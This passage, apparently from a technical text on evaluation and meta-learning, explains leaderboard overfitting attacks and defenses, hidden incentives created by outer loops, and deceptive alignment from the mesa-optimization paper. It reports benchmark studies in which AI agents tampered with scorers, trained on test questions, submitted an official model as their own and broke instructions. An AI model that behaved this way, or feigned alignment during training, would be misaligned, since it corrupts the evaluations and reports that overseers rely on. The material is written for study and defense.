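A single candidate's score is therefore typically off by a little over one point in either direction. The search reports only the highest score, however. The chance that a normally distributed error exceeds z standard errors falls roughly as e^(−z²/2). Among N candidates, the largest error lies near the point where this chance is 1/N, which gives

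z ≈ √(2 ln N).

This formula slightly overestimates the average, which is exactly 3.24 standard errors for 1,000 candidates and 4.38 for 100,000. With a standard error of 0.0126, the best of 1,000 candidates looks about 4 points better than it is, and the best of 100,000 looks about 5.5 points better.

Running a hundred times as many trials adds only 1.5 points to the error, because the error grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of trials. About 830 more validation items would cancel that increase. Even ten trillion independent candidates, roughly the number AutoML-Zero could process in one of its larger five-day runs, would raise the error to only about 9 points.

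The overestimate is usually smaller than this calculation suggests, because real candidates differ in quality and models that learn from the same data tend to fail on the same items. But it can still exceed the improvement a team hopes to measure. If all of Zoph and Le's designs had a true error rate of 5%, the luckiest would have beaten that rate by more than a percentage point on 5,000 images. That gap is over ten times their margin over the earlier model, so they needed a separate test set to support their claim.

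The formula uses the number of candidates and the number of items, and it doesn't depend on what a candidate is. If those numbers are the same, luck helps a learning algorithm no more than it helps a sorting program. Searching at a higher level affects overfitting only if it leads to trying more candidates or using the scores differently.

### When each query uses earlier answers

The calculation assumes that someone fixes all the candidates before seeing any scores. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) contrasts this with adaptive analysis, in which the experimenter designs each model after testing the previous ones. Zoph and Le's controller works adaptively, as do evolution and Bayesian optimization. Each score then carries a little information about the validation items, and a search can accumulate that information.

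Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe an attack that shows how quickly this can go wrong. Machine-learning competitions publish test items without their labels, and competitors submit lists of predicted labels for scoring. Suppose the labels are yes or no. The attacker submits k random lists, keeps those that score better than half, and takes a majority vote among them on every item. A typical kept list beats 50% by an amount of order 1/√n. Voting multiplies this small advantage by something of order √k, so the final list appears better than chance by an amount of order

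√(k/n).

With 4,000 labels and 1,000 random lists, the vote scores about 61%, although its accuracy on new items is 50%. Picking the single best list would give about 52.6%. The attack needs no knowledge of the task, and only its last submission depends on earlier answers.

Blum and Hardt's defense, the Ladder, limits how often the published score can change. The organizer chooses a step size η, and a program then handles each submission as follows:

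1. It computes the submission's loss, such as the share of wrong labels, on the hidden data.
2. It compares this loss with the lowest loss published so far.
3. If the new loss is lower by more than η, it publishes the new loss, rounded to a multiple of η.
4. Otherwise it publishes the old figure again.

Since the loss starts at no more than 1 and can't fall below 0, the published figure can change only about 1/η times. Every other answer repeats a number the competitor already has. The whole exchange therefore has a short description, which limits how many paths the competitor's choices can take. Blum and Hardt add up the chance of a large error over all these paths and get a worst-case error of order (log k / n)^(1/3).

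The proof gives only a weak guarantee for small datasets. With 1,000 queries and 4,000 items, the expression is about 0.12 before including the constants that the proof leaves out. The method did much better in practice. Blum and Hardt tested a version that sets its own step size by requiring an improvement larger than the estimated standard error of the difference between two submissions. Under an attack adapted to the Ladder, its error was no larger than expected from the best of k random guesses. On 1,785 real submissions to a photo-rating competition, it produced almost the same ranking as the ordinary scoreboard.

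The Ladder tracks only the best score so far. The reusable holdout of Dwork and colleagues can estimate the accuracy of every candidate. The analyst may use the training data freely but reaches the holdout data only through an algorithm called Thresholdout:

1. The analyst submits a model, and the algorithm computes its average score on the training data and on the holdout data.
2. If the two averages differ by less than a threshold, with some random noise added to the comparison, the algorithm returns the training average.
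3. If they differ by more, it returns the holdout average plus noise and subtracts one from a budget.
4. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

In the second step, the analyst learns only that the two averages roughly agree. The noise comes from differential privacy, a technique that ensures no single data item has much effect on the answers. The number of permitted queries can grow exponentially with the size of the holdout set, as long as the number of overfitted queries grows more slowly than the square of that size.

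Dwork and colleagues tested Thresholdout on pure noise. They generated 10,000 training items and 10,000 holdout items, each with a random label and 10,000 random attributes. They then kept attributes that seemed to correlate with the label in both sets and built a classifier from the best 500. It scored over 63% on an ordinary holdout set, although no classifier's true accuracy could exceed 50%. With Thresholdout and a threshold of 0.04, the reported accuracy was within about 0.04 of the true accuracy. The experiment used looser settings than the proof requires, so it supports the method but doesn't confirm the guarantee.

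### How much overfitting happens in practice

*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) tested whether a decade of test-set reuse had caused overfitting. The researchers built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and for ImageNet, a much larger image collection, following the original procedures closely. Existing models lost 3 to 15 points of accuracy on the new CIFAR-10 set and 11 to 14 on the new ImageNet set. The newest models generally lost the least. If tuning on the old test images had caused the losses, these models should have lost the most, because they came after the most tuning. Each extra point of accuracy on the old test set corresponded to 1.7 extra points on the new set for CIFAR-10 and 1.1 for ImageNet.

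The new images were probably harder to classify. When Recht and colleagues used only the ImageNet pictures that annotators most often matched to their class, average accuracy was 2 points higher than on the original test set. When they chose pictures that annotators matched about as often as those in the original set, it was 12 points lower. Their experiment can't rule out overfitting that lowers every model's accuracy by the same amount.

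*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, by Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, also from 2019, avoided the problem of harder images by studying 120 competitions on the website Kaggle. Kaggle normally divides each test set at random, shows competitors their scores on one part, and uses the other part for the final ranking. In the most popular accuracy competitions, with up to 35,000 submissions, the two scores stayed close. Even among the top 10% of submissions, any overfitting typically added less than one point to the score. The clear exceptions were competitions with very small test sets or with parts that were not comparable. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 test items as a reasonable minimum.

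In the most direct experiment, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026, *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*) trained 36,000 models on five image and language tasks. In each run they drew 30 combinations of settings and compared the one that scored best on validation data with the one that scored best on test data. Choosing on the test data inflated scores on every task, but usually by less than other sources of randomness, such as how the data was split. The ranking of model types hardly changed when all of them were tuned on the test data, but tuning only some of them this way would make the comparison unfair.

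Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, examined whether tuning makes the chosen model worse, which is a different matter from whether its score is too high. At any point in a search, the leader is the configuration with the best validation score so far. They define

overtuning = true error of the current leader − lowest true error of any leader so far.

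They estimate the true error on separate test data. To compare searches, they divide overtuning by the largest true improvement any leader made over the first configuration. Suppose the first configuration has an error of 20%, a later leader reaches 16%, and the search ends with a leader at 17%. The overtuning is 1 point, and the relative overtuning is 1/4. If the final leader had an error of 21%, the relative overtuning would be 5/4, and the team would have done better to keep the first configuration.

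Schneider and colleagues recomputed these figures from the records of seven large studies. They left out the 38.5% of runs in which tuning barely improved true performance at any point, because the ratio is unstable in those runs. Among the rest, about 60% showed no overtuning, but in about 10% the final choice was worse than the first configuration.

They then analyzed 14,400 random searches, each with 500 configurations, on datasets of 500, 1,000 or 5,000 items. Using 5,000 items instead of 500 cut the odds of overtuning by about 47%. Five rounds of five-fold cross-validation, which uses every item for validation in turn, cut them by about 38% compared with a single split. Flexible models were more prone to overtuning, and longer searches raised the odds, although this effect leveled off. Bayesian optimization, which uses earlier results to choose what to try next, overtuned slightly more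 often than random search but less severely. One of the two Bayesian methods also found settings that did significantly better on new data, so using earlier results is not harmful in itself.

These results are compatible because the studies differ in data size and in what they measure. A single split that reserves a fifth of 500 items leaves the evaluator only 100 for validation. If 500 candidates each had a true accuracy of 80%, the best score among them would then be about 11 points too high. With 10,000 validation items, it would be about 1.2 points too high. Noise can therefore easily hide real improvements in the smaller set, while they usually stand out in the larger one. Score inflation also differs from choosing the wrong candidate. A leader with an inflated score can still be the best choice, and a lead of a fraction of a point can go to the wrong candidate even when its score isn't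 visibly inflated.

The worst-case theory also still holds, because ordinary competitors don't behave like Blum and Hardt's attacker. Someone who only checks whether a new model clearly beats the previous best is in effect following the Ladder algorithm. Recht and colleagues add that standard training methods produce a limited range of models, so fewer of them can fit the test set by accident. Their data don't show which explanation matters more.

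An automated loop may lack both protections, since it can record every score at full precision and write arbitrary code. *AIRA_2* (2026), a study of AI research agents, lists several causes of the gap between validation and test scores: agents game their self-reported scores, bugs inflate results, lucky data splits let weak solutions survive, and the same validation set is used for both the search and the final choice. Like the Ladder's proof, *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) examines how much information about the validation set reaches an agent's final strategy. It considers whether a strategy that is hard to compress has exploited that set.

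### Setting the query budget, the feedback and the final test

A query budget should count every score the search receives, including scores from abandoned runs and parallel workers. For N independent trials, the reviewer can multiply the standard error by √(2 ln N) and check that the result is small compared with the improvement the team hopes to find. If it isn't, adding validation data will help much more than running fewer trials. When an adaptive search receives exact scores, √(k/n) is the safer guide. On 10,000 items, the voting attack gains about 2 points with 100 queries and about 21 with 10,000. A normal search will gain far less, but a reviewer who can't inspect how an agent uses its scores has no firm basis for assuming that its search is normal.

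Rounding the scores is not enough. Blum and Hardt proved that their attack still works when the answers are accurate only to within 1/√n, which is about 1.6 points for 4,000 items. The Ladder works because it usually releases no new number. Many searches need a score for every candidate to make progress, so the team can give them exact scores on one validation set and use the Ladder on a second set to confirm new leaders. All parallel workers should share one Ladder. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) found that the data needed for a given accuracy grow in proportion to the number of separate accounts, so ten workers with a Ladder each could need ten times as many items.

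The final test on fresh data should include the team's starting configuration, to show whether tuning made the results worse. The test set must also be large enough to show the difference. At 80% accuracy, a score has a standard error of 0.4 points on 10,000 items, but 4 points on 100 items. Small datasets require a compromise, because items set aside for testing can't be used in the search. Schneider and colleagues cite a study of 118 datasets in which reserving an extra set just for choosing the final configuration made the results worse. They recommend making that choice by repeated cross-validation when the team has enough compute.

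*Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) recommends keeping several test sets and reusing each one as a validation set after its round of evaluation, because a test set is no longer held out once the team acts on its result.

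## Checking what meta-learning rewards

Hyperparameter search chooses the settings of a learning procedure. Meta-learning uses machine learning to produce the procedure itself, usually by trying it on many tasks so that it also works on new ones. The outer loop rewards anything in the procedure that improves the result of a whole inner run, including effects that aren't part of any single training step's objective. This is why meta-learning works, but the outer loop can also reward behavior that nobody wanted.

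### Learned optimizers

An optimizer is the part of a training program that computes how to change a model's parameters at each step. It uses the gradient, which measures how the loss would change if each parameter changed slightly. Most optimizers, such as Adam, are formulas that people wrote. A learned optimizer replaces the formula with a small neural network.

*L-SR1* (2025) gives the usual form. Write xₖ for the model's parameters after k steps, f for the loss, and φ for the optimizer network, which has its own parameters Θ. The inner update is

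xₖ₊₁ = xₖ + φ(∇f(xₖ), xₖ, …; Θ),

and the outer loop chooses Θ to minimize

f(x₁) + f(x₂) + … + f(x_K).

At step 3, the optimizer network receives the current gradient and perhaps a record of earlier ones, but no information about later losses, which the outer objective includes. Suppose one version of Θ produces losses of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.8, and another produces 1.1, 0.7 and 0.4. The second has a higher first loss but a lower total, 2.2 against 2.7, so it scores better on the outer objective.

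*Lightweight and Versatile Learned Optimization by Recombination of Gradient History* (Choi, Maulana and Jung, 2026) describes a network trained to weight gradients from different periods of a run. The outer objective sums the held-out loss after each update. Training took 0.87 GPU-hours and used four small models, each with at most 8,450 parameters. The researchers then applied the learned optimizer unchanged to two small language models, using Adam for the input and output layers. Compared with using Adam throughout, this lowered validation loss by 8.4% on one model and 0.1% on the other.

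The choice of outer objective affects what happens during a run as well as at the end. VeLO, a learned optimizer from 2022 that took about 4,000 TPU-months to train, had the final loss as its outer objective, which didn't score the model a user would get by stopping a run early. Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky (2026), in *Celo2*, attribute VeLO's unusual behavior in the middle of a run to this objective. Their own optimizer, Celo2, used the average loss over the run as its outer objective, and on one image task it reached VeLO's final loss in about half as many steps.

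Results also depend on who tunes the optimizer. Celo2 was trained on 8-by-8-pixel images, yet Moudgil and colleagues report that it beat a well-tuned variant of Adam on a 1.3-billion-parameter language model. In a comparison by Choi and colleagues on 12 other tasks, it did 6% worse than Adam. Users have to set Celo2's learning rate themselves. Its developers normally tried seven values per task, while Choi and colleagues used the recommended configuration, which may explain part of the difference.

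### Discovered learning rules and agents that write them

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from the rewards it gets for its actions. In *disco rl* (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025), an outer loop discovers the learning rule. The agents make some predictions that have no preset meaning, and a meta-network defines the loss that each agent minimizes. The meta-network starts out random. Many agents learn with it in parallel, each in its own environment, and the outer loop changes the meta-network in the direction that would improve their performance. Finding that direction requires a gradient of a gradient, because the outer loop has to differentiate through the agents' training. *Scalable Meta-Learning via Mixed-Mode Differentiation* (Kemaev, Calian and colleagues, 2025) cuts the memory this takes by more than a factor of ten.

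A rule discovered on 57 Atari games also worked on two collections of environments that weren't used to discover it. The agents' predictions, whose meaning wasn't defined in advance, came to carry information about large upcoming rewards and how varied the agent's future actions would be. However, the rule is a neural network, so a reviewer can't look for overfitting by reading it line by line, as the AutoML-Zero researchers did with their formulas.

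Code is easier to inspect, and *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (2025) suggests that many such systems could benefit from having a language model in the loop. Yu, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent*, go further and use two language-model agents as the outer loop. The inner system is a numerical optimizer with a neural network that learns to steer it. A task agent rewrites the code of both, and a hyper agent rewrites the task agent's instructions and its own. Each new version is trained and then scored by

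(f₀ − f_T) / (f₀ − f*),

where f₀ is the initial value of the function to be minimized, f_T is the best value found and f* is the true minimum.

Over 100 rounds, the average score on 16 test functions rose from 0.883 to 0.967. The best human-designed competitor scored 0.894. The paper's headline gain of 121.7% compares their leads over CMA-ES, the lowest scorer at 0.834. The largest jump came in round 63, after the hyper agent wrote instructions for itself to examine past edits more systematically and for the task agent to add local search.

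The search seems to have used the same test functions as the final comparison, so selection may have inflated the result, although the system also did well on other sets of problems. A more serious weakness is that the evaluator uses values of f₀ and f_T returned by the candidate's own code. If f* is 0, f₀ is 100 and f_T is 10, the correct score is 0.90. If a bookkeeping error made the code return 1,000 for f₀, the score would rise to 0.99, and the outer loop would keep the error.

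### Incentives that an outer loop reveals

These systems learn from fixed datasets, test functions and games, where designers usually want long-term effects. In other settings, a model can change the data it later receives. A news recommender can predict clicks better by learning what its readers like, but also by changing what they like or driving away readers who are hard to predict.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, define auto-induced distributional shift as a change in the data that an algorithm causes through its own behavior. Such a shift can be welcome, as when a collision warning prevents the collision. They call an incentive for a behavior hidden if the behavior would improve a learner's performance but the learner wouldn't acquire it even with unlimited capacity and training. They test experimentally whether an outer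 loop can reveal a hidden incentive while the performance measure stays the same.

Their main outer loop is population-based training. It trains many learners in parallel and, after every interval of T steps, does the following:

1. It measures the performance of each learner.
2. It replaces the worst 20% with copies of learners from the best 20%, including both parameters and hyperparameters.
3. It randomly alters the hyperparameters of all learners, but not their parameters.

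Most hyperparameter searches influence what a model learns only through its settings. Population-based training also copies model parameters, so it can select directly for what a model has learned.

The first test is small enough to work out by hand. At each step, the learner predicts two random numbers, A and B, and its loss is the sum of the squared errors. Both have a mean of zero, and A has a variance of 1. B has a variance of σ², unless the learner's previous prediction for A was above 0.5, in which case B is zero. The intended solution is to predict zero for both.

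Predicting p for A adds p² to the expected loss, so moving p from 0 to just over 0.5 raises the loss by 0.25. From the next step on, the move also removes σ² from the loss. The intended solution has an average loss of 1 + σ² per step, while the loss with the shifted prediction settles at 1.25. Shifting therefore lowers the total loss over time when σ² is greater than 0.25. If σ² is 1, the loss per step falls from 2 to 1.25, and the reduction at the second step more than offsets the increase at the first.

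Gradient descent on the present loss doesn't account for this gain. The previous prediction has already determined B's variance, so the average gradient with respect to p is 2p, which pulls p back toward zero. Population-based training, however, compares learners by their loss at the last step of each interval. Random variation in A pushes some learners' predictions above 0.5, and those learners tend to have lower losses because B has become predictable. The outer loop then copies them, along with their shifted predictions.

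The second test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous move:

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting always raises the present reward by 1/2 and lowers the next step's reward by 1. An agent that always cooperates averages 0, and one that always defects averages −1/2. The inner loop counts only the present reward, so the agent is supposed to defect. Cooperating is a failure because the agent gives up present reward to improve its future situation.

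The ordinary learners passed both tests almost every time without meta-learning, but often failed with population-based training. Failure was more common in larger populations, which are more likely to contain an unusual learner that scores well. It was also more common with shorter intervals, because the outer loop could intervene more often.

Krueger and colleagues also ran control experiments on the prisoner's dilemma test. In one, the outer loop used REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, to maximize total reward over the last T steps. Agents then cooperated only if T was greater than 1, so a longer time horizon is enough to reveal the incentive. But population-based training produced cooperation even when T was 1. Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action, also produced cooperation in 10 of 30 runs with no outer loop, but this required a particular starting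 state and an artificial first memory. The researchers' explanation is that an agent that cooperates now probably cooperated last time, so cooperating tends to coincide with the better situation.

### The recommendation simulation and context swapping

Krueger and colleagues then simulated a news service with ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step, a user arrives, a small neural network chooses the top article, and the user clicks on an article. Users of that type become more interested in the top article's type, and more or less likely to return depending on how much the top article interested them. The network learns only to predict clicks. Every 10 steps, the outer loop compares 20 recommenders by accuracy and replaces the worst with copies of the best, without changing any hyperparameters.

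The outer loop made the recommenders accurate sooner. It also made users' interests change faster and further, and sped up changes in who used the service. Among recommenders with more than 60% accuracy, those with the outer loop caused more change than equally accurate ones without it. Below 60%, they caused less, perhaps because only good predictors can benefit from the change. Both kinds of change were built into the simulation, so it shows that an outer loop can increase such effects, but not how much real recommenders change people.

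The proposed remedy, context swapping, gives N learners N copies of the environment and moves every learner to a different copy at each step. A learner that gives up present reward then benefits the competing learner that uses that copy next. If N is larger than the number of steps between outer-loop updates, no learner returns to the same copy before the next update.

Context swapping reduced failures in both unit tests to nearly the level without an outer loop. The main exception was a population of 10 with an interval of one step, where agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time. In the news simulation, context swapping made no significant difference to the shift caused by population-based training, even though 20 learners and an interval of 10 met the condition. All copies of the simulation started with the same users but diverged as the recommenders influenced those users, so the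 best behavior could differ between copies. Krueger and colleagues consider the method unsuitable for environments that diverge in this way.

These experiments come close to isolating the effect of searching at a higher level. No learner could edit its score and the performance measure stayed the same, yet adding an outer loop changed what the learners did. Population-based training also passes parameters on to later rounds, so its results alone can't show whether the higher-level search or the inheritance caused the change. But the REINFORCE outer loop, which doesn't copy one learner over another, also revealed the incentive. The cause seems to be that rewards count over a longer period, in an environment that earlier actions can change. It is easy to lengthen that period without noticing by adding an outer loop, but the Q-learning result shows that the same behavior can arise without one.

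### When the search finds another optimizer

The learner in the first unit test consists of two adjustable numbers and contains no representation of the future gain. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) considers whether training could produce a model that pursues an objective of its own. It defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. The training process is the base optimizer, and its criterion is the base objective. If the resulting model is also an optimizer, it is called a mesa-optimizer and its criterion the mesa-objective. People trained Celo2 specifically to optimize, whereas a mesa-optimizer could arise on any task where internal search helps.

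Their argument begins with conditions that make internal search useful. Suppose training can apply P units of optimization, and the model will face N situations that each need a different policy. Training can use f(x) units to build a model that performs x units of search in whatever situation it meets. It spreads the rest over all N situations, so each one gets

(P − f(x)) / N + x.

If P = 100 and f(x) = x², the best choice with two situations is x = 1, which raises the total only from 50 to 50.5. With twenty situations, the best choice is x = 10, which doubles the total from 5 to 10. Varied tasks therefore favor models that search, as do large model size, memory and a bias toward compact solutions. Penalties on computing time discourage them. Gradient descent must also be able to reach such a model through a series of small improvements.

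Training selects models by their outputs, so it can't distinguish between objectives a model might acquire that lead to the same outputs. If every door in the training mazes is red, an agent that looks for doors and an agent that looks for red objects get the same score, but they would behave differently in a maze with blue doors. Hubinger and colleagues argue that many wrong objectives usually fit the training data, and that some of them are simpler or require less computation than the right one.

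"Risks from Learned Optimization" treats deceptive alignment as the most concerning case. A deceptively aligned model satisfies the base objective during training so that it can pursue its own objective later. According to the paper, this can happen only if the model's objective extends across parameter updates, the model understands that training selects it for a particular objective, and it expects the threat of modification to end. In the paper's example, an agent wants to reach corner B in as many of five episodes as possible, but the first two are training episodes that reward corner A. If it goes to B immediately, training changes its objective and it reaches B only once, whereas going to A in both training episodes lets it reach B in the remaining three.

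One objection is that a network can perform well by using many learned rules of thumb, without any internal search or single objective. Hubinger and colleagues concede that search may be neither necessary nor sufficient for a coherent objective, and that "optimizer" has no precise general definition. Another objection is that even if most objectives that fit the data are wrong, training doesn't pick one at random and may be biased toward the right one. Their paper gives informal reasons to expect otherwise, but no measurements.

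Deception also requires conditions that are hard to meet. Ordinary training that scores each episode separately gives a model no obvious reason to develop an objective that extends across updates. This reason to doubt deception is weaker for systems with an outer loop, because in the unit tests, population-based training selected behavior that increased later reward even though the inner loop rewarded only immediate results. The tests don't show that such a learner would understand its training or plan around it.

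Recent systems provide only indirect evidence. Oh and colleagues' agents developed useful predictions that nobody had specified. This supports the idea that training can build unplanned internal structure, but these predictions are not objectives. Reward hacking that a model learns in training can spread to other behavior, but this can happen without internal search.

The agents of Yu and colleagues are a closer parallel. People had instructed the hyper agent to encourage new algorithms. By the end, it was telling the task agent that a patch that merely adjusted the current optimizer "will score ZERO", although the scoring formula has no such rule. The task agent was therefore searching under a criterion that the outer loop had written and that differed from the evaluator's. But this criterion was in plain text, in a system designed to rewrite its own instructions, so the case provides little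 evidence about hidden objectives in a trained network.

### Testing for effects across inner loops

A reviewer can start by listing everything that one step or inner loop can change and that carries over to a later one. For the news recommender, the list includes users' interests and the mix of users who return. For the hyper agent, it includes both agents' instructions, their notes on the problem and the stored versions of the code. If every inner loop starts with a fresh model and the same data, the list may contain only the learning rule.

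For each item, the reviewer can compare the immediate loss from changing it with the possible later gain, as with 0.25 and σ² in the prediction test. If the gain could be larger than the loss, the team can run the system with and without the outer loop, using the same performance measure and random seeds. The team should measure the item directly, because accuracy can improve either when the model learns to predict its users or when it changes them. Comparing runs at equal accuracy, as Krueger and colleagues did, helps separate a side effect of better learning from an effect of the outer loop.

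If the outer loop increases the change, the team can try longer intervals and smaller populations. It can also remove the delayed gain without changing the rest of the task. In the prediction test, this would mean keeping B's variance at σ² whatever the learner predicts for A. If the predictions for A then return to zero, the delayed gain was the cause. Context swapping is another possible comparison, but the news simulation shows that a shift can persist despite swapping even when an outer loop is responsible.

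The length of the inner run needs its own test. Yu and colleagues trained each candidate for 5 epochs, or passes through the training problems, during the search, but trained the winner for 20. A search like this can favor candidates that learn quickly and then stall, so the team should also train some runners-up for the full 20 epochs.

To check whether a model has learned the wrong objective, the team can separate features that always occurred together in training, for instance by making the doors blue and other objects red. This can expose an agent that learned to look for red objects, but it may miss a deceptively aligned model, which would behave well in any test it took to be part of training. Hubinger and colleagues suggest selecting models by their internal workings as well as their outputs, but in 2019 they considered the available methods for inspecting networks too limited for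 this.

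## Protecting the evaluator when an agent edits the training code

In most of the searches described so far, people decided in advance which code the search could change. A language-model agent that does machine-learning work usually has more freedom. It gets a folder of code and data, called a workspace, where it can read and edit files and run commands. The scoring script and the test data are often in the same folder. The agent can then raise its score by changing the scorer or copying the answers instead of training a better model.

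### A small research loop

Karpathy's autoresearch is a simple example. An agent tries to improve the training of a small language model on a single graphics processor. The file *prepare.py*, which prepares the data and contains the scoring function, stays fixed. The agent may change anything in *train.py*, whose roughly 630 lines define the model, the optimizer and the training loop. A person writes the agent's instructions in a third file, *program.md*.

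Each experiment trains a model for five minutes. The score, validation bits per byte, measures how well the model predicts text it hasn't trained on, and lower is better. The agent keeps an edit if it improves the score and otherwise restores the previous version. Karpathy's *AutoResearch Explorer* reports about 12 experiments an hour, or 100 overnight. *karpathy just turned one gpu into a research lab*, from Garry's List, shows a run of 83 experiments in which the agent kept 15 changes, such as halving the batch size and adding a short warmup.

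The scoring function is fixed, but *train.py* calls it, prints the result and enforces the time limit. An agent could therefore train for longer, or print a lower number, without touching *prepare.py*.

Agents still seem to behave well in this loop. Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026), in *BAITBENCH*, ran it with five agents and saw no clear cheating, even when they set impossible targets or told the agents that a funding demonstration depended on strong results. They credit the detailed instructions and the rule that the agent must log every experiment. But they made only a few runs, and the same approach failed on their own benchmark.

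### Write access and read access

RewardHackingAgents, the benchmark by Atinafu and Cohen, shows what each protection does by itself. Its three tasks are predicting credit risk from a table, classifying CIFAR-10 photographs and judging whether a sentence is positive or negative. Every run starts with a fresh workspace containing a training script, a scoring script and the data. The agent proposes edits, and a runner applies them, trains the model and scores it.

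The benchmark has four access regimes. To lock the scorer, the runner computes the score with a clean copy of the code kept outside the workspace, so the agent can still edit its own copy but gains nothing by it. To deny the test data, the runner blocks any attempt by the training script to open those files. Atinafu and Cohen first ran scripted attacks, with 120 runs per regime for each of two language models. The results were the same for both models:

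| Regime | Tampering succeeded | Leakage succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 100% | 100% |
| Scorer locked | 0% | 100% |
| Test data denied | 100% | 0% |
| Both | 0% | 0% |

Write access and read access therefore need separate protections. Because the attacks were scripted, these figures show only that the protections work against those attacks, not how often an agent would try one.

As a control, the researchers ran an agent that makes no edits, and their detectors raised no false alarms. Without protection, though, the reported score differed from the trusted one in 7 of 120 control runs with one model and 4 of 120 with the other. A mismatch therefore justifies inspecting a run but doesn't prove tampering.

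In the natural runs, the prompt asked agents to improve the metric and didn't mention tampering. The agents tried to tamper in 50% of runs and never tried to read the test data. That 50% is not an estimate for current agents, because the models were small and old: TinyLlama, with 1.1 billion parameters, and Qwen1.5, with 7 billion. Each model ran in two agent conditions of equal size, and Atinafu and Cohen report only the combined rate, which was 50% for both models. The rate would be the same if agents in one condition tampered every time and agents in the other never did, so it may come from the design of one agent. Any edit to the scoring script also counted as an attempt, whatever its purpose.

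The comparison between regimes is more informative than the tampering rate, because locking the scorer cut successful tampering from half of the runs to none with the same agents and tasks. There was no outer loop and no run inherited anything from an earlier one, so access to the evaluator was enough to cause the tampering.

Locking the scorer increased the median runtime of natural runs by 25 to 31%, but full protection added only about 2% to the control runs. Atinafu and Cohen explain that natural agents trigger more evaluations, each of which needs a trusted calculation. The added runtime therefore depends mostly on how often the loop calls the trusted scorer. As with the slow checks in program search, a team could run the trusted scorer only when the loop is about to keep an edit.

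### Training on public tests and submitting finished models

A runner can't hide test data that anyone can download. In *PostTrainBench*, Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) gave each agent a base language model, which has learned to continue text but not to follow instructions. The agent had ten hours on one H100 graphics processor, with internet access, to train the model for one of seven public benchmarks. The rules forbade training on the test data, changing the evaluation code or starting from another model. A language model then checked each run's code and data for violations, and a run that broke the rules received the untrained model's score.

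Claude Opus 4.6 did best, with an average of 23.2%. The untrained models averaged 7.5%, and their developers' official instruction-tuned versions averaged 51.1%. Opus 4.6 also had the most violations. The judge flagged it for contamination 12 times in 84 runs, out of 23 flags across five agents.

Some agents put test questions directly into their training data. MiniMax M2.5 loaded all 448 questions of a science benchmark, repeated them ten times, and wrote in a code comment that this was to overfit. Opus 4.6 copied test problems into a training script as "synthetic" examples, and once added a suffix to the function names, which made the copying harder to spot. Kimi K2.5 was less direct. It read a health benchmark's grading criteria and wrote training data to match them.

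Other cases could have been accidents. Opus 4.6 used a public dataset that contains problems derived from a coding benchmark. GPT-5.1 Codex Max repeatedly trained on a subset that was labeled "train" but held a benchmark's evaluation data.

After its own training attempts produced garbage, Kimi K2.5 also submitted the official instruction-following version of the model in place of its own, and admitted this in a comment. In early trials with simpler prompts, a Codex agent edited the evaluation framework to inflate its scores.

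Rank and colleagues suggest that more capable agents are better at finding exploits. Their results support this only weakly, since Gemini 3.1 Pro came second with 21.6% and had no flags. The judge may also have missed some cases and flagged others wrongly.

### Shortcuts in the data

BAITBENCH contains a different kind of shortcut, which an agent can take without touching the scorer or opening a forbidden file. In one of its three tasks, each row of a table belongs to an entity, such as a customer, and the agent has to predict

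y = β·x + b + noise,

where x holds the row's 50 features, β is the same for everyone and b is an offset specific to the entity. The features carry no information about b. But the same entities appear in the training data and the public test, so an agent can estimate b by averaging an entity's known values. Suppose a customer always spends $40 more than the features suggest. The average captures the $40, which improves the public score, but it is useless on a hidden test with new customers.

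The second task's training data contains near-copies of the public test rows, so an agent can look up their values. In the third, the labels are random coin flips, so an agent that doesn't cheat should get an accuracy of about 50%. The scorer is read-only, but the agent can read the file of test labels, which it has been told to use only through the scorer.

Prasad and colleagues ran seven agents on 180 task variants each. Two language models judged the submissions and, on average, classified 57.1% as reward hacking. The rate ranged from 20.8% for Kimi K2.5, which often ran no experiments, to 76.1% for Claude Opus 4.6. By task, the rate was 82.5% with shared entities, 72.5% with near-copies and 16.3% with coin flips. The coin-flip rate understates rule-breaking because agents often used the forbidden labels to compare models, but the judges counted only shortcuts that affected the submission.

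Some of this may not be cheating. For a company that keeps serving the same customers, averaging their past values is good modeling. In half of the runs, the agents were asked only for the best public score and could not have known that the hidden test would contain new entities. In the other half, the prompt included a warning against shared entities and duplicates, and the rate was still 54.0%, compared with 60.2% without the warning. Another judge found that six of the seven agents showed they were aware of the shortcut in at least 88% of the runs where they took it.

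Instructions worked better in *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), a study of 22 models on cybersecurity tasks. The strictest prompt cut cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%. But four models cheated more when told not to, and the remaining cheating shifted from searching the web for solutions toward probing the test infrastructure. An instruction can also drop out of an agent's working memory. In PostTrainBench, GPT-5.1 Codex Max noted that it was not allowed to use an API key to generate training data, then did so more than four hours later. A key that worked only for the scorer would have prevented this.

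### How much current models differ

Newer models have replaced most of those in these studies. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which reports how often 20 models cheat on ordinary agent tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheats in 0.8% of runs and GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1%, while Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheats in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) adds that Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash reached 62.8% and that the seven lowest rates all belong to OpenAI and Anthropic models.

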